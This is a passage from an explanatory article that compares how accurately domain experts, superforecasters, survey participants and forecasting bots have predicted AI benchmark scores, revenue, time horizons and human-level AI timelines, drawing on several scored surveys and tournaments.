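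The descriptions did contain useful cues. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, a language model made by OpenAI, on 6,000 earlier pairs with their outcomes. Its accuracy on 1,585 new pairs rose from about 52% to 77%. The full system was right on 29 of the researchers' 45 pairs, seven more than the majority vote. That lead could be chance, unlike the result on the full set. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained in a similar way matched or beat leading general-purpose models.

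Useful cues existed, so the researchers probably failed because they had little chance to learn them. Researchers don't practise on 6,000 scored pairs. When they read a paper, they usually learn about the method and its results together, so they have no reason to guess the results first.

The test also gave specialists no results from earlier, smaller runs, which are their main advantage when planning an experiment. Judging strangers' methods from a summary is more like forecasting whether a published study will replicate, a task in which research training helped little. A team forecasting its own next training run might do much better.

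### Four AI milestones that surprised almost everyone

In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters made forecasts about AI, nuclear weapons, climate and other subjects in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score was at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

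Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but even the median didn't beat the trend rule. These results cover all 38 questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and simple rules do well on such questions.

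On AI, the experts did better than the superforecasters. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
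| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four outcomes depended heavily on how fast language models improved, so they were not independent. If they had been, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence that the experts knew more. If they count as one piece of evidence, the ratio is closer to three. The 38 questions also included other indicators of AI progress, which this average leaves out.

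The experts may also have been more accurate on AI because they tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI did progress fast. Climate experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters did, but this made them less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

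Progress was faster than expected on all four of these questions, so to separate knowledge from optimism we would need AI questions on which progress was slower than expected.

### The time horizon and hard coding problems

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, also runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. In spring 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% chance of success instead of 50%. The best model had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April.

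The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among the experts and 3.5 among the superforecasters. The table below compares these forecasts with the three doubling times METR published in January.

| Forecast or rule | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Doubling time |
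|---|---|---|
| Public | 3.0 hours | 255 days |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 216 days |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 209 days |
| Trend since 2019 | 3.7 hours | 196 days |
| Trend since 2023 | 5.8 hours | 131 days |
| Trend since 2024 | 10.9 hours | 89 days |

METR's doubling times are for the 50% horizon, so the comparison is approximate. Even so, all three groups forecast slower growth than the slowest of the three trends. The difference between experts and the public was 24 minutes, much smaller than the difference between trends.

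On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The best result so far can't go down, so the public's median was already too low. The experts' median would be right only if no model beat that result by more than about 18 minutes before the end of the year. METR's tasks may also be too limited to give an exact final figure to score.

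The three groups disagreed more about when a model would have an 80% horizon of eight hours, with median years of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, the reverse of the pattern on the four milestones from 2022. From the Mythos result, even the slowest of METR's trends would reach eight hours in early 2027, so it should soon be clear whether the experts had a good reason to expect a slowdown.

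In late 2025, an earlier wave of the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

The experts probably did underestimate progress, but by much less than the apparent five-year error. The benchmark changes its problems over time, and GPT-5.2's score came from one quarter's set, which had only 15 hard problems, according to a reader's comment. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. On such a small set, a model that could solve 20% of similar problems would get five or more right about one time in six. No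 median forecast for 2026 has been published for superforecasters or the public, so we can't tell whether the experts' forecast was any worse than theirs.

### Better on benchmarks than on revenue

The widest set of scored AI forecasts comes from a survey that asked people around the end of 2024 and in early 2025 about the coming year. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, covers the 421 participants, most of whom came through AI Digest's social media posts and newsletter. Of the participants, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less.

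Some participants also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The last column of the table shows how many of those ranges contained it.

| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 is expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
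| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

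On the five benchmarks, the median forecast was much closer to the outcome than a forecast of no change. The participants' ranges contained the outcome about 81% of the time on average, almost exactly the intended rate, whereas the COVID-19 experts' ranges were much too narrow. But only about a third of the AI participants gave usable ranges, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

Only 58% of the forecast ranges for revenue contained the outcome. Part of the error came from the survey, because its starting figure for OpenAI was several months old. Epoch AI puts the companies' true starting revenue at about $6.4 billion. Many participants who explained their forecast expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to $19.2 billion at most, but it grew almost fivefold. On public concern about technology, a forecast of no change would have been much closer to the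 outcome than the median forecast.

The answers to both kinds of question came within a year, so slow feedback can't explain the difference. Epoch AI suggests that good data to extrapolate from was scarcer for real-world effects. Benchmark scores are easy to find, while private companies publish revenue only occasionally. Those companies' finance staff could probably have forecast revenue much better, even without knowing anything about machine learning.

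Participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in several areas. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category. Three events are too few to judge anyone's skill, but on the weapons question many participants mistakenly thought models would not give non-experts much help in making such weapons. According to Epoch AI, superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated this help in a separate study.

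Inside knowledge may have misled participants on Cybench, where the best reported score was 20 points above the median forecast. Those who explained low forecasts often argued that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because a model that is good at hacking draws scrutiny, which was a plausible broken-leg cue.

The survey can't show whether specialists had an advantage, because it has no lay group and Epoch AI doesn't compare the forecasts with a trend rule. Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmark results slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference could be due to chance. News had a larger effect on accuracy. The median FrontierMath forecast was far too low before OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, and somewhat too high afterwards. A layperson who read the announcement could have made the same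 adjustment.

The organisers have since opened a new edition with questions about benchmarks, revenue and public opinion (AI Futures Project, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*). Its results would be much more useful if a group of laypeople also answered the same questions.

Future surveys could also use AI forecasting bots as a baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had been ahead by about 20 points. The professionals are generalists, so the result doesn't show how AI specialists would do. But a company has little reason to pay a specialist whose forecasts are no better than a bot's.

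### How good was the 2016 survey?

The longest record comes from 2016, when Katja Grace and her colleagues asked machine-learning researchers how many years it would be until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI could do each of various narrow tasks. In February 2023, one analyst scored the median forecasts for 32 of these tasks. By his count, the researchers had expected about nine to be possible by then, and ten were. Their Brier score was 0.21.

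He compared this with the scores the researchers would have earned if they had expected each task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come 1.5 times as soon (0.29). Both are worse, so the researchers' general sense of how fast AI would progress was about right. But ten of 32 is 31%, and a person who gave every task a 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21. That is a demanding standard, because nobody knew that share in 2016, but it means the researchers' score isn't much evidence that they could tell which tasks AI would master first. Better evidence is that the score worsened to 0.31 when the analyst randomly shuffled the forecasts among the tasks.

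His method probably made the researchers look like worse forecasters than they were. He treated any task between its 10% and 50% dates as having only a 10% chance, although the researchers' own estimate for a task near its 50% date was close to 50%.

Other people disputed some of his decisions about which tasks counted as done. After reading comments, he changed his decisions on two tasks, playing StarCraft and explaining moves in a game, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. Counting one more task, writing a good high-school essay, would have raised it to 0.24. He estimated that the number of completed tasks could be anywhere from seven to 15.

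Much of this dispute comes from the survey's wording. A task counted as "feasible" if a leading laboratory could have achieved it within a year of trying, whether or not any laboratory tried. The researchers gave a 90% chance that AI could beat people at Angry Birds by 2022. The analyst marked this as a miss, though it isn't clear that any major laboratory seriously tried.

The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show whether machine-learning researchers forecast better than informed amateurs would have. Forecasts have also changed sharply since. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from late 2019 that asked similar questions. The year by which forecasters gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 in the first survey to 2034 in the second. Language models had improved a great deal in those three years,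 which could justify a large change, but a 25-year shift shows that the earlier date had little evidence behind it.

### Dates that nobody can score yet

Forecasts of human-level AI can be tested for consistency before their dates arrive. Zhang and colleagues asked some researchers for the year by which human-level AI would have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. Both questions are about the same belief, but the researchers who gave years implied timelines about 57% shorter. At that rate, a group whose probabilities implied a 40-year timeline would say about 17 years if asked for a year instead.

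A person with a well-founded estimate shouldn't be so sensitive to the wording. The same gap appeared in the 2016 survey, and it is larger than most of the differences between groups of forecasters. This sensitivity fits the expectation that specialists have little to go on when they predict the arrival of human-level AI. The researchers' overall date barely moved, from 2058 to 2060, but a stable answer isn't evidence of accuracy. Among the 49 people who took both surveys, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this could be chance.

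Short-term accuracy also doesn't show whose estimates of long-term AI risk to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100. Either side of the disagreement over long-term risk could still be right.

One of the tournament's next tests will come in 2030, when it will be clear whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written extensively about advanced AI, has affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the outcome will have been nine times as likely under the experts' forecast. If he hasn't, it will have been only about 1.09 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast, which is almost no evidence in their favour.
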